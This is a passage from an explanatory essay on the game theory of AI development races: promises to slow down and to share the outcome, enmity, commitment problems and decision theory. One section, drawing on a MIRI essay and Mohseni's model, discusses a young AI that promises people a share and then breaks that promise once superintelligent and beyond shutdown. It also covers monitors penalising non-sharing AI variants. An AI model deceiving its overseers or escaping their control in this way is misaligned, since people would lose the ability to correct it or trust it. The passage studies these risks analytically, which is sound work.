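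Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for example by letting an outside evaluator of AI systems, such as METR, station staff inside the company. This is the step in Amodei's three-step plan that bears most directly on the lag between companies, though states would face a harder verification problem. But it only makes pacing possible. Even with a very short lag, racing by both firms remains an equilibrium, so each needs a reason to expect the other to pace.

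The lag model also assumes that a hidden system earns no money and endangers nobody until its owner deploys it. A company might use an unreleased model to speed up its research. Its lead would then grow faster during the lag than the formula assumes, which would shorten the permissible lag. A hidden system could also cause a disaster before anybody outside the company knew it existed, which would make cheating less attractive to a company that recognised the danger.

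### When restraint is what nobody can see

A delay in learning what a rival has done can also discourage a firm that wants to stop. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, study firms that can never restart development once they stop. Neither firm can threaten to resume racing, so a firm that stops must rely on its rival to follow. If each firm immediately sees what the other does, both stop in time. Once the danger is high enough, each prefers to stop if its rival has stopped, so the first to stop knows that the other will follow.

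If a rival is slow to notice that a firm has stopped, the firm falls behind while the danger continues. When the average delay is long enough, racing until disaster strikes becomes an equilibrium. In the paper's example, with a year as the unit of time, the delay must exceed 15 years, although continued racing leads to disaster after one year on average. The threshold is this high because racing forever is worth only 1.2 times the current yearly profit, while an immediate joint stop is worth 10 times. A 6 per cent chance that the rival will notice before disaster strikes is therefore enough to justify stopping alone. If racing were less disastrous, the rival would have to notice sooner for stopping alone to be worthwhile.

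The same paper adds the possibility that a rival is "crazy", meaning that it will never stop. Suppose each firm believes there is only a 10 per cent chance that the other is rational, with the rest of the example unchanged. With an average delay of 2 units, two rational firms might stop immediately or race forever, and both outcomes are equilibria. If the delay falls to 1.25, stopping immediately is no longer an equilibrium. A firm now loses little by waiting to see whether its rival stops, but if both wait, neither stops, and every equilibrium is a race to disaster. At a delay of 0.8, a firm does better by stopping first than by racing forever, so endless racing is no longer an equilibrium.

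More transparency therefore does not always help. In this example, a modest improvement makes matters worse, but only for firms that have little trust in each other. With the original delay of 2 units, a firm would be willing to stop first if it thought its rival was more than about 17 per cent likely to be rational. This problem does not arise in Fudenberg and Koh's later model, in which firms can resume racing, but that model also has no crazy firms.

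### A race that somebody can win

The model may not carry over fully to Alice and Bob. Its numbers are illustrations, not estimates. If its unit of time is one year, its discount rate of 3 makes a dollar of profit next year worth about 5 cents today, so its firms are far more impatient than most companies. Safety also advances at the same speed whatever the firms do, so they can't speed it up by moving staff and computing power from capability research to safety research. In reality, the chance to do this is one of the main reasons for slowing down, so the model probably understates what a joint slowdown could achieve.

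Alice must also be willing to carry out her threat. In the prisoner's dilemma she is, because racing is her best response if Bob races. In Chicken, racing is not her best response because a catastrophe is certain if both race, so Bob may not believe her threat. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries, where a government that discovers a breach in time restarts development if recovering its strategic position is worth the extra cost and risk. Gan assumes that it is. The threat is therefore most useful when racing is dangerous enough that both sides want to avoid it, but not so dangerous that neither would resume it.

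The most important difference is that no firm ever wins in Fudenberg and Koh's models, whereas Alice or Bob may win for good. A firm that falls behind in the models earns less but stays in business. In the model where firms can change speed at any moment, it can also keep responding to the leader, at least until a disaster. In the example with a hazard of 0.9, a cheat who races secretly for the critical lag of 0.61 units ends up about 0.3 ahead. If a lead of 0.2 were already a decisive advantage, Alice would have to discover the cheating within 0.4 units, because after that her renewed racing could no longer hurt Bob. The model's critical lag would then be too long, and the model would understate how much monitoring she needs.

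These results therefore apply only to the slowdown promise, and only while the race is still open. Alice cannot enforce the sharing promise by threatening to resume racing, because Bob has to keep that promise only after he has won and the race is over.

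## What does a promise to share the outcome add?

Before Alice considers whether Bob would keep the promise to share, she should work out what it would be worth if he did. The examples below therefore assume that the winner and its successors always keep any promise to share.

*How LDT helps reduce the AI arms race*, a short blog post by Leake (2023), ties the promise to share the outcome to the promise to slow down. Leake imagines two chief executives who each want to build a superintelligence that will take over the universe and satisfy their own values. Logical decision theory (LDT) is a family of theories in which an agent chooses the best policy, given that others may predict or mirror it, rather than the best act taken alone. Leake advises each executive to slow down their company's capability work now and, if they win, to tell their superintelligence to serve a mixture of both executives'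 values instead of theirs alone.

The loser's weight in the mixture depends on how likely the loser was to have won instead, and on how likely both executives were to follow the procedure. If Alice wins and her AI concludes that Bob would have raced or kept everything for himself, Bob gets little or nothing. Leake relies on the AI being clever enough to judge this correctly. The mixture also has to be set so that Bob can't increase his weight by threatening to do harm.

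According to Leake, a chief executive who races loses on balance, because racing only slightly improves the chance of winning, while it causes more catastrophes and forfeits a share in the cases where the other side wins. Leake makes an exception if Alice is very certain that her superintelligence will be aligned (pursue the values she meant to give it) no matter how fast she goes, since Bob then has little to offer her and she has no reason to slow down. But Leake doubts that she should be so confident while qualified researchers keep telling her that she might be wrong.

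The post contains no numbers, and whether racing really brings a net loss depends on them.

### What a kept promise is worth

The following arithmetic, which is not Leake's, uses the invented payoffs from the earlier tables, in which a lone racer wins 80 per cent of the time and avoids catastrophe with probability σ. Suppose Alice and Bob split the outcome equally if both slow down, and share nothing if either races.

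Suppose first that value is linear in the share, so half of the outcome is worth half as much as the whole. If both slow, Alice gets half for certain, which is worth 0.5, the same as her even chance of everything without the promise. What she gives up if she wins equals what she receives if Bob wins. Racing alone still brings her 0.8σ, so the threshold for σ stays at 0.625 and the promise adds nothing. Excluding her from the share if she races leaves her no worse off than having no promise, since she would then get nothing from Bob's victory.

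Now suppose both developers are risk-averse and value a share at its square root. The whole outcome is still worth 1, but a guaranteed half is worth 0.707. Racing alone is still worth 0.8σ, so slowing is better if σ is below about 0.88.

The table shows Alice's payoffs when σ is 0.8 and *d*, the chance of avoiding catastrophe when both race, is 0.5.

| | No sharing | Equal shares, linear value | Equal shares, square-root value |
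|---|---|---|---|
| **Both slow** | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.707 |
| **Alice races, Bob slows** | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| **Alice slows, Bob races** | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| **Both race** | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

With no sharing, or with linear value, this is a prisoner's dilemma. With sharing and square-root value, it becomes a stag hunt, because Alice does better by slowing if Bob slows, though she still does better by racing if he races. A promise that excludes racers can make a joint slowdown stable, but it gives nobody a reason to slow down alone.

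Leake's exception also depends on risk aversion. If Alice is certain that haste does no harm, σ is 1 and racing alone is worth 0.8 to her, which is more than 0.707, so she races. If she instead values half of the outcome at 0.9 of the whole, she slows down even though she is sure that racing is safe, because she might still lose the race.

### Should a racer get a share?

A promise to share can instead make racing more attractive if a developer that races can still collect. Suppose Bob slows and Alice races. She keeps everything if she wins, and Bob still gives her half if he wins. With linear value, racing alone is now worth 0.9σ to her, and slowing is better only when σ is below about 0.56.

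A promise to share works much better if the winner has to share equally no matter what either developer did during the race. If Bob slows, Alice gets 0.5 by slowing and 0.5σ by racing. If Bob races, she gets 0.5σ by slowing and 0.5*d* by racing. So she does better by slowing whatever he does, provided that each additional racer adds some danger. This holds even with linear value, because she gets the same share whether she wins or loses.

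The drawback is that this rule requires more of Bob, who may have to hand over half of everything after a race in which he has already broken the slowdown promise.

### Why the deal has to come before the result

How much a developer gains from sharing depends heavily on how quickly extra resources lose their value to it. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) gives an example in which they lose value faster than under a square-root utility function. The United States and China each control 10 units of resources, and each has an even chance of gaining a decisive advantage. The winner would control 10,000 units and the loser 1. If they agree to share, each gets 5,000.

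The essay gives both powers logarithmic utility, so every tenfold increase in resources is worth the same amount to them. On this scale, 10,000 units have a value of 4 and 1 unit has a value of 0. The gamble has an average value of 2, the same as a guaranteed 100 units, so each power should accept any guaranteed amount above 100. The deal offers 5,000.

On the same scale, half of the resources are worth about 92 per cent as much as all of them. If Alice and Bob valued resources this way, neither would race for an 80 per cent chance of victory, even if racing were perfectly safe.

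The gain depends on how badly the loser would fare. If the loser kept 1,000 units instead of 1, the gamble would be worth about 3,160 units. The deal would still be better, but by much less. The gain also depends on what the winner wants the resources for. A chief executive who wants a long and comfortable life can get almost all of it from a tiny share. One who wants as many happy people as possible to exist may value the last galaxy about as much as the first, so neither the square root nor the logarithm would describe that person's values. Forethought notes that people with impartial moral aims may value resources more linearly. If so, the most idealistic developers could gain the least from an equal split.

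Deals of this kind work only while the result is uncertain. Forethought compares them to insurance, which you can't buy after lightning has struck your house. Before the race ends, each side gives up part of a possible victory in return for protection against defeat. Afterwards, the winner would give away 5,000 units and get nothing back.

The gains shrink well before that. The essay measures them as the *surplus*, the part of the 10,000 units left after each side receives what its gamble is worth to it.

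| Chance that the United States wins | Surplus from a deal |
|---|---|
| 50% | 9,800 |
| 90% | 6,016 |
| 95% | 3,688 |
| 99% | 879 |

Both sides will accept an equal split only if the favourite's chance of winning is below about 92 per cent. Above that, the favourite will insist on more than half.

Waiting for better information reduces the surplus on average, even when one side is already ahead. Suppose the United States has an 80 per cent chance of winning, so the surplus is about 8,410, and that in a year its chance will be either 70 or 90 per cent, with equal probability. The surplus will then be about 9,350 or 6,020, which averages 7,685. The average falls because a move towards even odds adds less than an equal move away from them removes. The side that is behind should therefore be keen to settle early, while the leader has some reason to hold out. Forethought argues that the side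 behind can solve this by offering the leader a larger share, drawn from the surplus that delay would have destroyed.

However, people who don't yet know who will win also know little else about the world they are dividing up, so they may sign away resources whose value they understand only later. Forethought considers this the main worry about early deals and suggests capping how much anyone can commit, or agreeing in advance on grounds for cancelling a deal that was plainly foolish when the parties made it. Deals that expire and must be renegotiated would also limit the damage, but both sides might then race to strengthen their positions before the renegotiation.

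### How enmity makes developers careless

In these tables, Alice considers a total victory by Bob as bad as a catastrophe. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) lets that judgement vary through a parameter called *enmity*, written *e*. A team gets a payoff of 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − *e* if another team succeeds. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't care who wins. At 0.4, it considers a rival's success 40 per cent as bad as a disaster, and at 1, just as bad.

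Each team in this model chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, instead of simply slowing or racing. Each team also has a capability between 0 and μ (mu), with every value equally likely. The team with the highest score, capability minus safety, builds the first AI. The winner's safety level is the probability that the AI works as intended, and otherwise there is a disaster. The larger μ is, the more the race depends on capability and the less a team gains by reducing safety.

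Suppose no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety slightly is a little more likely to win, and winning matters more to a team with greater enmity. But the cut also makes a disaster more likely in the cases where the team would have won anyway. With *n* teams, the two effects balance when safety equals μ/(*en*). If that figure is above 1, the teams choose full safety.

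Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With two teams and μ at 1, their formulas give these risks of disaster:

| What the teams know | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% |
| Their own capability | 67% | 56% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 42% |

Halving the enmity reduces the risk in every row. Adding teams usually increases it. When teams know nothing about capabilities and the enmity is 1, having five teams raises the risk from 50 to 80 per cent. But when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, extra teams make the race safer, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals.

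The table also shows that teams who know nothing are the safest. Fudenberg and Koh, by contrast, found that hidden capabilities make a slowdown harder to sustain. The results differ because the teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose only once. They can use what they learn to judge how hard they have to compete, but not to catch a cheat and respond.

### How a share reduces enmity

Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing technology, merging projects or agreeing on common aims. A credible promise to share the outcome works similarly by narrowing the gap between winning and losing. If the enmity is 1 and the winner promises the loser a quarter of the outcome, the winner keeps 0.75 and the loser gets 0.25, so losing is two thirds worse than winning. Under the model's formulas, the teams then behave as though their enmity were two thirds. If they know nothing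 about capabilities, the risk of disaster falls from 50 to 25 per cent. With an equal split, their effective enmity is 0 and neither has any reason to cut corners.

Sharing helps a great deal in this model even though value is linear. The loser gets its share however careless either team has been, just as it does under the rule that the winner must share no matter who raced.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds such a promise to the model, except that the winner gives to good causes instead of to the loser. Under a windfall clause, firms commit to donating much of any extremely large profits they make from AI. In this version the pledge takes effect only if every competitor has signed, so no firm risks being the only one bound by it. The main example has two firms that know each other's capabilities, with μ at 2 and enmity at 0.5. The risk of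 disaster is about 23 per cent without the clause and zero if the firms pledge the whole prize. The firms themselves are better off with the clause if they consider giving the prize to those causes no more than about 40 per cent as bad as a disaster.

A firm can gain by promising away everything it might win when its rival makes the same promise, because the two promises together remove both the danger and the reason to cut corners. The more dangerous the race would otherwise have been, the more willing firms are to sign.

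In the model, a leader who already knows that it will win also has a reason to share, which insurance alone wouldn't give it. Suppose Alice's capability is 0.6 above Bob's and the enmity is 1. If she is fully careful, Bob can overtake her by cutting his own safety to just under 0.4, and he will, because an almost 40 per cent chance of the full payoff is better than nothing. To stay ahead, Alice has to cut her safety to 0.6, at which point Bob could pass her only by making disaster certain. She then wins the race, but her expected payoff is only 0.6.

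Now suppose they agree that the winner will give the loser 29 per cent. Bob could still overtake a fully careful Alice, but a 40 per cent chance of keeping 71 per cent is worth about 28 per cent to him, slightly less than he gets by losing. Alice can therefore be fully careful, win and keep 71 per cent for certain, more than the 60 per cent she expected without the promise.

Bova and colleagues reach a similar result for donations. As long as firms consider the donations no more than half as bad as a disaster, a leader that would otherwise cut corners can always find a pledge that benefits it. They conclude that firms would rarely want to abandon a pledge during the race just because they had learned who was ahead. But a leader so far in front that it would be fully careful anyway gains nothing from sharing. A leader whose AI is already built and working also gains nothing, because its rival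 can no longer overtake it.

Sharing also addresses only the competition between developers. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates this competition from two other reasons to go fast: developers discount the future, and they don't bear all the harm a disaster would cause. Even if Alice and Bob shared everything equally, both might still hurry because they were impatient or because most of the victims would be other people.

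### Rivals who would rather gamble

Armstrong and colleagues mention that enmity could be above 1, meaning a team would prefer a disaster to its rival's success, but they leave this case out of their model. A commenter on Leake's post thought it might be common. The commenter wrote that the heads of today's AI companies might accept a compromise, but that people who are more hostile to each other may find contributing to an enemy's happiness so repulsive that they prefer an all-or-nothing gamble to splitting the outcome.

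If value is linear and nobody shares after a race, greater enmity makes Alice less willing to slow down. If her enmity is 1.5, a total victory by Bob is worth −0.5 to her. An equal split is worth 0.25, with 0.5 for her own half and −0.25 for his. Racing alone is worth 0.7σ, so she slows only if σ is below about 0.36, compared with 0.625 when her enmity was 1. At an enmity of 2, an equal split is worth no more to her than a catastrophe, so she would not slow down however dangerous the race was.

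Limits on how each side may use its share could make the split less repulsive. Forethought suggests ruling out uses such as building weapons, or anything others would consider a major wrong. If such limits made Alice indifferent to what Bob did with his half, the split would again be worth 0.5 to her. An unrestricted victory by Bob would still be worth −0.5, so she would now slow whenever σ was below about 0.71. But after winning, Bob would have to honour those limits as well as hand over Alice's half.

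## Why might the winner or its successors break the promise to share?

Another commenter on Leake's post doubted that the winner would share. Leake treats slowing down and sharing as one procedure, but before she wins, Alice can only slow down, and nothing she does by then settles whether she or her successors will share later. She can tell herself and Bob that she means to share, but the commenter dismissed this as cheap talk, game theorists' term for statements that require no sacrifice and bind nobody. Once in power, her successors would have no incentive to share.

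This hurts Alice even if Bob's side is trustworthy. Under Leake's procedure, Bob's AI gives her a large share only if it concludes that her side would have done the same for him. If her successors would have kept everything, she may get little if Bob wins, even though she slowed down and meant to share. The commenter concluded that slowing was not clearly better for her than racing, but that she still had a reason to make her successors more likely to share.

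### The same promise before and after the race

As in the earlier example, Alice values a share of the outcome at its square root. Before the race is decided, an equal split is worth 0.707 to her and an even chance of everything is worth 0.5, so she promises to share. After she wins, the split is still worth 0.707, but keeping everything is worth 1. Her values haven't changed, but she no longer needs insurance against losing.

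Economists call such a plan *time-inconsistent*, meaning that it is best at the start but no longer best when the time comes to carry it out. *The Inefficient Use of Power* (Powell 2004) describes an example from Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. A poor majority governs a country in which a coup is worthwhile for the rich elite only when times are bad. To prevent one, the majority has to promise low taxes for years to come. But good times will probably return, and the majority will then have reason to raise taxes because it no longer fears a coup. The elite foresees this and stages its coup while times are still bad. The coup destroys part of the country's income, so a lasting deal would have left both groups better off.

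The majority can't solve this by signing a contract. *Why Not A Political Coase Theorem?* (Acemoglu, 2002) explains that people who hold political power cannot bind their future actions, because no outside agency is strong enough to make them comply. Two companies in the same country normally do have such an agency, since either can take the other to court. But the courts protect Alice only while the state is stronger than the winning company and willing to act against it.

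### When the weaker side acts first

If Alice expects Bob to gain a decisive advantage and keep everything, she may take drastic action before he gets it, such as racing at full speed, sabotaging his systems or urging her government to attack his data centres.

Building on work by the political scientist James Fearon, Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, derives a condition under which such a conflict breaks out even though both sides know all the facts and would gain from a deal. The two sides divide a benefit worth 1 in each period. A benefit in the next period counts δ times as much as one now, so the whole stream is worth *V* = 1/(1 − δ). Each side can fight to lock in a payoff, but fighting destroys some of the benefits.

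Let *a* be what Alice can expect if she fights now, *b* what Bob can expect if he fights now, and *b*′ what he could expect by fighting in the next period, when he will be stronger. To stop Alice from fighting, Bob has to offer her at least *a*. The most he can hand over immediately is the whole of this period's benefit, which is 1. As for the future, she won't believe any promise that leaves him with less than *b*′, because he could get that much by force. The deal therefore fails if

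*a* > 1 + δ(*V* − *b*′).

Powell rearranges this as

δ*b*′ − *b* > *V* − (*a* + *b*).

The left side is how much Bob's power grows in one period, and the right side is what the two parties together would save by not fighting. Bargaining breaks down when the shift in power is larger than the saving.

With a discount factor δ of 0.9, the whole stream is worth 10. Suppose a fight now would destroy a fifth of it and give each side an even chance of winning the rest, so each expects 4. By next year, Bob's chance of winning a fight will be 90 per cent. He could then expect 7.2 from fighting, so he can credibly promise Alice at most 2.8 from next year on. Even if he also gives her all of this year's benefits, which are worth 1, his offer is worth only 1 + 0.9 × 2.8, or 3.52, to her today. She fights, and the two expect 8 in total instead of 10. If Bob's chance were going to rise only to 80 per cent,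 he could credibly offer her 4.24 and she would accept. In this example, bargaining fails if his chance next year is above about 83 per cent.

In the extreme case, Bob gains a decisive advantage and could take all the future benefits without a fight, so *b*′ is 10 and he can credibly offer only the 1 he has now.

Bob may badly want the deal. Monteiro and Debs (2018) point out in *An Economic Theory of War* that in Fearon's and Powell's models, the rising side benefits from peace because it can keep growing. Bob will therefore make generous promises before the race is over whether or not he intends to keep them, so Alice learns little from them. Her doubts about the sharing promise can also undermine the slowdown promise, because she has more reason to race if she expects to get nothing when Bob wins.

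The threat of renewed racing, discussed earlier, doesn't have this problem as long as the race is undecided. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, each player's options and power stay the same from round to round. Powell shows that his condition can therefore never hold in such a game.

Bob might also break his promise out of fear. Powell analyses one kind of dispute in which the thing being bargained over is a source of power, such as high ground on a border, so conceding it strengthens the other side and leads to new demands. Giving Alice half of the world's computing power would be a concession of this kind. Bob might be content for Alice to live in luxury but unwilling to give her the means to challenge him again.

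### Why parties that alternate in power share

Political rivals often leave something for each other. In Dixit, Grossman and Gul's *A Theory of Political Compromise*, two parties divide a pie in every period, indefinitely, and the party in power has the final say. Each party's strength changes randomly over time. The parties can still reach a tacit compromise without a contract because the one in power today may be out of power later. In the published version, *The dynamics of political compromise* (2000), the ruling party's share depends on its present strength and on whether it has been stronger since it last took office. Constitutional rules that require large majorities are meant to restrain the party in power, but they can reduce compromise.

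In a simpler model by the political scientist Rui de Figueiredo, which Powell summarises, this cooperation depends partly on how often each party expects to govern. Each party has a policy that the other can overturn when in office. A party gets 1 in any period when only its own policy is in force, 0 when only its opponent's is, and something in between, say 0.7, when both are. If the parties are patient enough and each governs half the time, they leave each other's policies alone, because 0.7 in every period is better than 1 in half of them. If one party expects to govern 80 per cent of the time, it does better by overturning its opponent's policy whenever it can and accepting retaliation in the other 20 per cent.

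A party that will govern for ever gets a payoff of 1 in every period by keeping everything, so it has no selfish reason to compromise, however pleasant coexistence might be. Bob is in this position once he has a decisive advantage. Alice will never be in power, so she can't reward him for sharing or punish him for refusing.

In de Figueiredo's model, a weak party that happens to win office knows that its opponent will soon return and will have little to fear from it. The weak party therefore protects its policy with bureaucratic obstacles that are hard to remove, even though they make the policy less effective. De Figueiredo found that fiscal conservatives in American states were significantly more likely, when their political position was weak, to propose a line-item veto, which lets a governor strike out single items of spending. A developer that expected to lose its lead, and expected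 nothing from its rival afterwards, would have a similar reason to entrench itself while it could.

### Leaders, owners and governments

Alice is more likely than any successor to keep her promise, since she made it. But she would also be judging whether Bob had earned his share, because Leake leaves that judgement to the winner's AI, which Alice would own. She could withhold his share without thinking of herself as breaking a promise if she decided that Bob had slowed down less than he claimed. After a long race between secretive companies, that would rarely be hard to believe.

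New leaders and owners have less reason to feel bound by a predecessor's promise. Powell lists the inability of one Congress to bind the next among the reasons bargainers can't commit to future divisions, and the same applies to a company whose control changes hands. If the winner hands over the loser's share year by year, the promise holds only if every new leader chooses to continue. If each has a 90 per cent chance of continuing, the chance that ten in a row will do so is only about 35 per cent. Handing over the whole share at once would avoid the repeated decisions, but a later leader with a decisive advantage could take it back.

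A government that takes over the winning company is no longer an outside agency that might have enforced the promise. Elections push the governing party to compromise with the domestic opposition, which may win next time, but not with Bob's company, which doesn't compete for office, especially if Bob is foreign.

### AI systems that made promises when they were weak

An AI with goals of its own might break the promise to both developers, leaving Alice, who built it, with no more than Bob.

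*AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, an essay by staff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), imagines a deal in which people let a young AI that they could still shut down grow into a superintelligence. In return, the AI promises to use a significant fraction of the universe's resources to build a future that people would consider wonderful. The MIRI staff expect it to break this promise. They argue that people have a sense of honour because their ancestors dealt with the same partners repeatedly, and a general dislike of cheating was easier for evolution to produce than an instinct to cheat only when it was safe. They think training is unlikely to produce the same general dislike in an AI. Without it, the AI would need a practical reason to keep its word, and nobody could punish a superintelligence for breaking it.

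Even if the AI could somehow bind itself, people would still have to distinguish it from an AI that was lying, or that was sincere but wrong about what it would later become. The essay compares them to someone considering a used car priced at $8,000. The car is worth $10,000 if it works and nothing if it doesn't, so the buyer should be at least 80 per cent sure that it works. Sellers who notice that the buyer can't tell working cars from broken ones will offer the broken ones.

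The MIRI staff also argue that the weak AI and the superintelligence are in effect different people, so the superintelligence may not keep the weak AI's promise, just as an adult doesn't usually feel bound by promises made at the age of four.

Mohseni's two-period model of bargaining between humanity and AI has a more hopeful result. People can halt the AI's development after the first period, and they will if they expect the later agreement to give them less than they have now, even when another agreement would make both sides better off. Mohseni proves that this loss disappears if the AI can commit in the first period to the share people will get in the second.

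Enough alignment would also work. Mohseni measures alignment as the weight, from 0 to 1, that the AI gives to human welfare instead of its own goal. Suppose the AI no longer needs people and has all the bargaining power. People will then let it continue only if this weight is at least κ/(κ + *u*′). Here κ is how much one more unit of resources adds to the AI's goal, and *u*′ is how much one more unit adds to human welfare at the point where people are as well off as if they had halted. The weight must be at least 0.9 if κ is nine times *u*′, and at least 0.99 if κ is 99 times *u*′. These figures depend on the units used to measure the two kinds of benefit. But if a more capable AI always finds better uses for resources while people's needs stay much the same, the required weight approaches 1, which is perfect alignment.

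In one of Mohseni's numerical examples, people wastefully halt a moderately aligned AI in more cases than a completely unaligned one. The moderately aligned AI treats them better in the first period, so they have more to lose by letting it continue.

An AI that keeps its promises might not stay in charge either. Mohseni also considers a population of AI variants that grow in proportion to the resources they keep. If the aligned variants leave 10 per cent of their resources to people, variants that leave nothing will spread unless penalties take at least 10 per cent of their resources on average. Monitors who catch half of them would have to confiscate at least a fifth of the resources of each one they catch.

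Mohseni and the MIRI staff disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Mohseni shows what a commitment device would achieve if somebody could build one, while the MIRI staff doubt that people could recognise a binding commitment. Alignment would make a promise mostly unnecessary, because an AI that cared about people as much as Mohseni's formula requires would already want to share with them.

### When the winner might still share

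The race may never produce a decisive advantage. Powell doubts that differences in economic growth shift military power fast enough to meet his condition for war, and finds the mechanism easier to see in legislatures, where one election can transfer most of the power. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, notes that rational bargainers may be able to avoid war if power shifts gradually. He expects AI to be more dangerous in this respect, because new abilities may appear suddenly and AI systems may speed up their own improvement. His analysis covers AI about as powerful as humanity and excludes far stronger systems, which he compares to people who step on anthills.

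In the earlier example, a more gradual shift may prevent a fight but still leave Alice with a small part of what Bob promised. If Bob's chance of winning a fight rises from 50 to 90 per cent over four years instead of one, by 10 percentage points a year, the condition for a breakdown doesn't hold in any of those years. But by the end, Alice could expect only 0.8 out of 10 by fighting, so Bob would have to offer her only slightly more than that to keep the peace, rather than an equal split.

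The winner may also care about keeping its word, or may not want everything. Whether others can rely on these motives is a separate question. How strong the motives must be depends on how much the winner promised to share. In the next table, the value of a share is again its square root, and the last column assumes an even chance of winning.

| Loser's share | Cost to the winner of sharing | Value to the loser | Value of the deal before the race |
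|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1% | 0.005 | 0.1 | 0.547 |
| 10% | 0.051 | 0.316 | 0.632 |
| 25% | 0.134 | 0.5 | 0.683 |
| 50% | 0.293 | 0.707 | 0.707 |

A promise to share a quarter provides almost 90 per cent of the benefit of an equal split, but the winner loses less than half as much by keeping it. If breaking her word would feel like a loss of 0.1 to Alice, she would keep a promise to share a tenth but break a promise to share a quarter. Developers who doubt each other's promises might therefore do better with a modest promise than with a promise to share equally.

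Even if sharing would cost the winner little, the winner still needs a reason to do it. Mohseni makes this point about the hope that AI will create so much wealth that people become cheap to support. An AI that neither needs people nor cares about them still loses something by leaving them anything. A winner who feels nothing about breaking a promise also loses something by sharing, however small the loser's share.

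If the leader pays part of what it promises in advance, the other side doesn't have to trust it for that part. This payment is the 1 in Powell's condition, the amount the rising side can hand over at once. It helps only when either Alice or Bob is ahead, because equal payments would cancel out while they are level. The leader also has little to pay with compared with what it may later owe. In Forethought's example, each power controls 10 units before the race is decided and promises the other 5,000, so the leader could cover only 0.2 per cent of its debt by handing over everything it had. A stake in the leader's company is a claim on future profits, so although it may look like a larger payment, somebody would still have to make the winner honour it.

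The leader's technology is already worth a great deal. If Bob gave Alice enough of it to keep her close behind him, he would be less likely to gain a decisive advantage, and she would depend less on his promise. But she could also use the technology to race.

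## Can a disposition to keep promises replace enforcement?

Bob could trust Alice to share, without being able to force her, if she were the kind of person who keeps a promise even when doing so no longer benefits her. Philosophers disagree about whether a rational person can be like that. They have mostly debated this using thought experiments about deserts and poison, but these apply quite well to a developer that promises to share its winnings.

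### Paying the driver

In Parfit's hitchhiker, a puzzle that goes back to the philosopher Derek Parfit, a traveller is dying in the desert. A driver offers a lift to the city if the traveller agrees to withdraw $1,000 there and hand it over. The driver can't collect the money by force, but can detect lies with 99 per cent accuracy. Yudkowsky and Soares count death as a loss of $1,000,000 in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017).

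A traveller who would pay expects to lose $10,990, from a 99 per cent chance of paying $1,000 and a 1 per cent chance of dying because the driver misjudges an honest answer. A traveller who would not pay expects to lose $990,000. It is clearly better to be someone who would pay, but once the traveller reaches the city, paying brings no further benefit.

During the race, Alice is like the traveller because she needs Bob to hold back, and he may do so only if he believes she will share. Winning is like reaching the city. But Alice's problem is harder because the traveller pays a thousandth of what the rescue is worth, while she may owe half of everything, and because Bob has no lie detector.

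*Causal decision theory* recommends the act with the best effects, which in the city is keeping the money. *Evidential decision theory* recommends the act you would most like to learn you had chosen. Because the traveller already knows that the rescue has happened, learning of a $1,000 payment would only be bad news, so this theory also recommends keeping the money.

Yudkowsky and Soares propose *functional decision theory*, one of the logical decision theories. An agent who follows it treats her decision as the output of a procedure and chooses the output that would have the best results, including its effect on anyone who predicts the procedure. The driver's prediction depends on that output, so the agent pays. Under *updateless* theories, an agent similarly carries out the policy that looked best before she learned how things turned out.

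| Theory | Advice before the race is decided | Advice after Alice has won |
|---|---|---|
| **Causal** | Bind yourself to share if this will make Bob slow down or share | Keep everything unless bound |
| **Evidential** | Bind yourself to share if you can | Keep everything unless bound |
| **Functional or updateless** | Adopt a policy of sharing if Bob's treatment of you depends on it | Share if his treatment of you depended on it, even if nothing binds you |

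The sharing promise in the last row is more demanding than the traveller's promise to pay. The traveller has already received the lift when payment is due, whereas Alice must share if she wins, even though she would have received a share only if she had lost. Decision theorists call this kind of case a *counterfactual mugging*, in which someone asks you to pay because you would have received a reward if a coin had landed the other way.

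Yudkowsky and Soares point out that causal and evidential agents would bind themselves in advance if they could. They argue that if it is rational to bind yourself to an act, it is also rational to be someone who predictably performs it without being bound. In a related puzzle, Newcomb's problem, a predictor puts $1,000,000 in a box only for people it expects to leave a separate $1,000 behind. Causal theorists usually reply that the puzzle rewards irrationality. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the predictor rewards people for what they will do, not for how they decide.

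The matter is still disputed. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz writes that he thinks the theory is wrong and that he refereed their paper for a philosophy journal, which rejected it.

Even if functional decision theory is right, following it doesn't guarantee honesty. If Bob would slow down and share no matter what he expected Alice to do, his choice wouldn't depend on her policy, so an Alice who followed the theory and won would keep everything.

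The theories can also disagree about whether to slow down at all. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a prisoner's dilemma between two people who know that they reason identically. A causal agent defects because her choice can't affect the other person's, while evidential and functional agents cooperate. Alice and Bob do not reason identically, so an evidential Alice has to consider how likely Bob's choice is to match hers. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, each gets 0.5 if both slow and 0.3 if both race, and if only one races, the racer gets 0.8 and the other gets 0.2. With those payoffs, she should slow only if a match is more than 75 per cent likely. For a functional Alice, the match has to come from similar reasoning. A chip shortage that would slow both companies doesn't count, because it is no evidence of what Bob would decide.

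### Intending to drink the toxin

In *The Toxin Puzzle*, Kavka (1983) asks whether you can intend to do something you will have no reason to do. A billionaire offers you $1,000,000 if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner checks your intention. If you pass, the money reaches your account in the morning, hours before you are due to drink, and you are free to change your mind.

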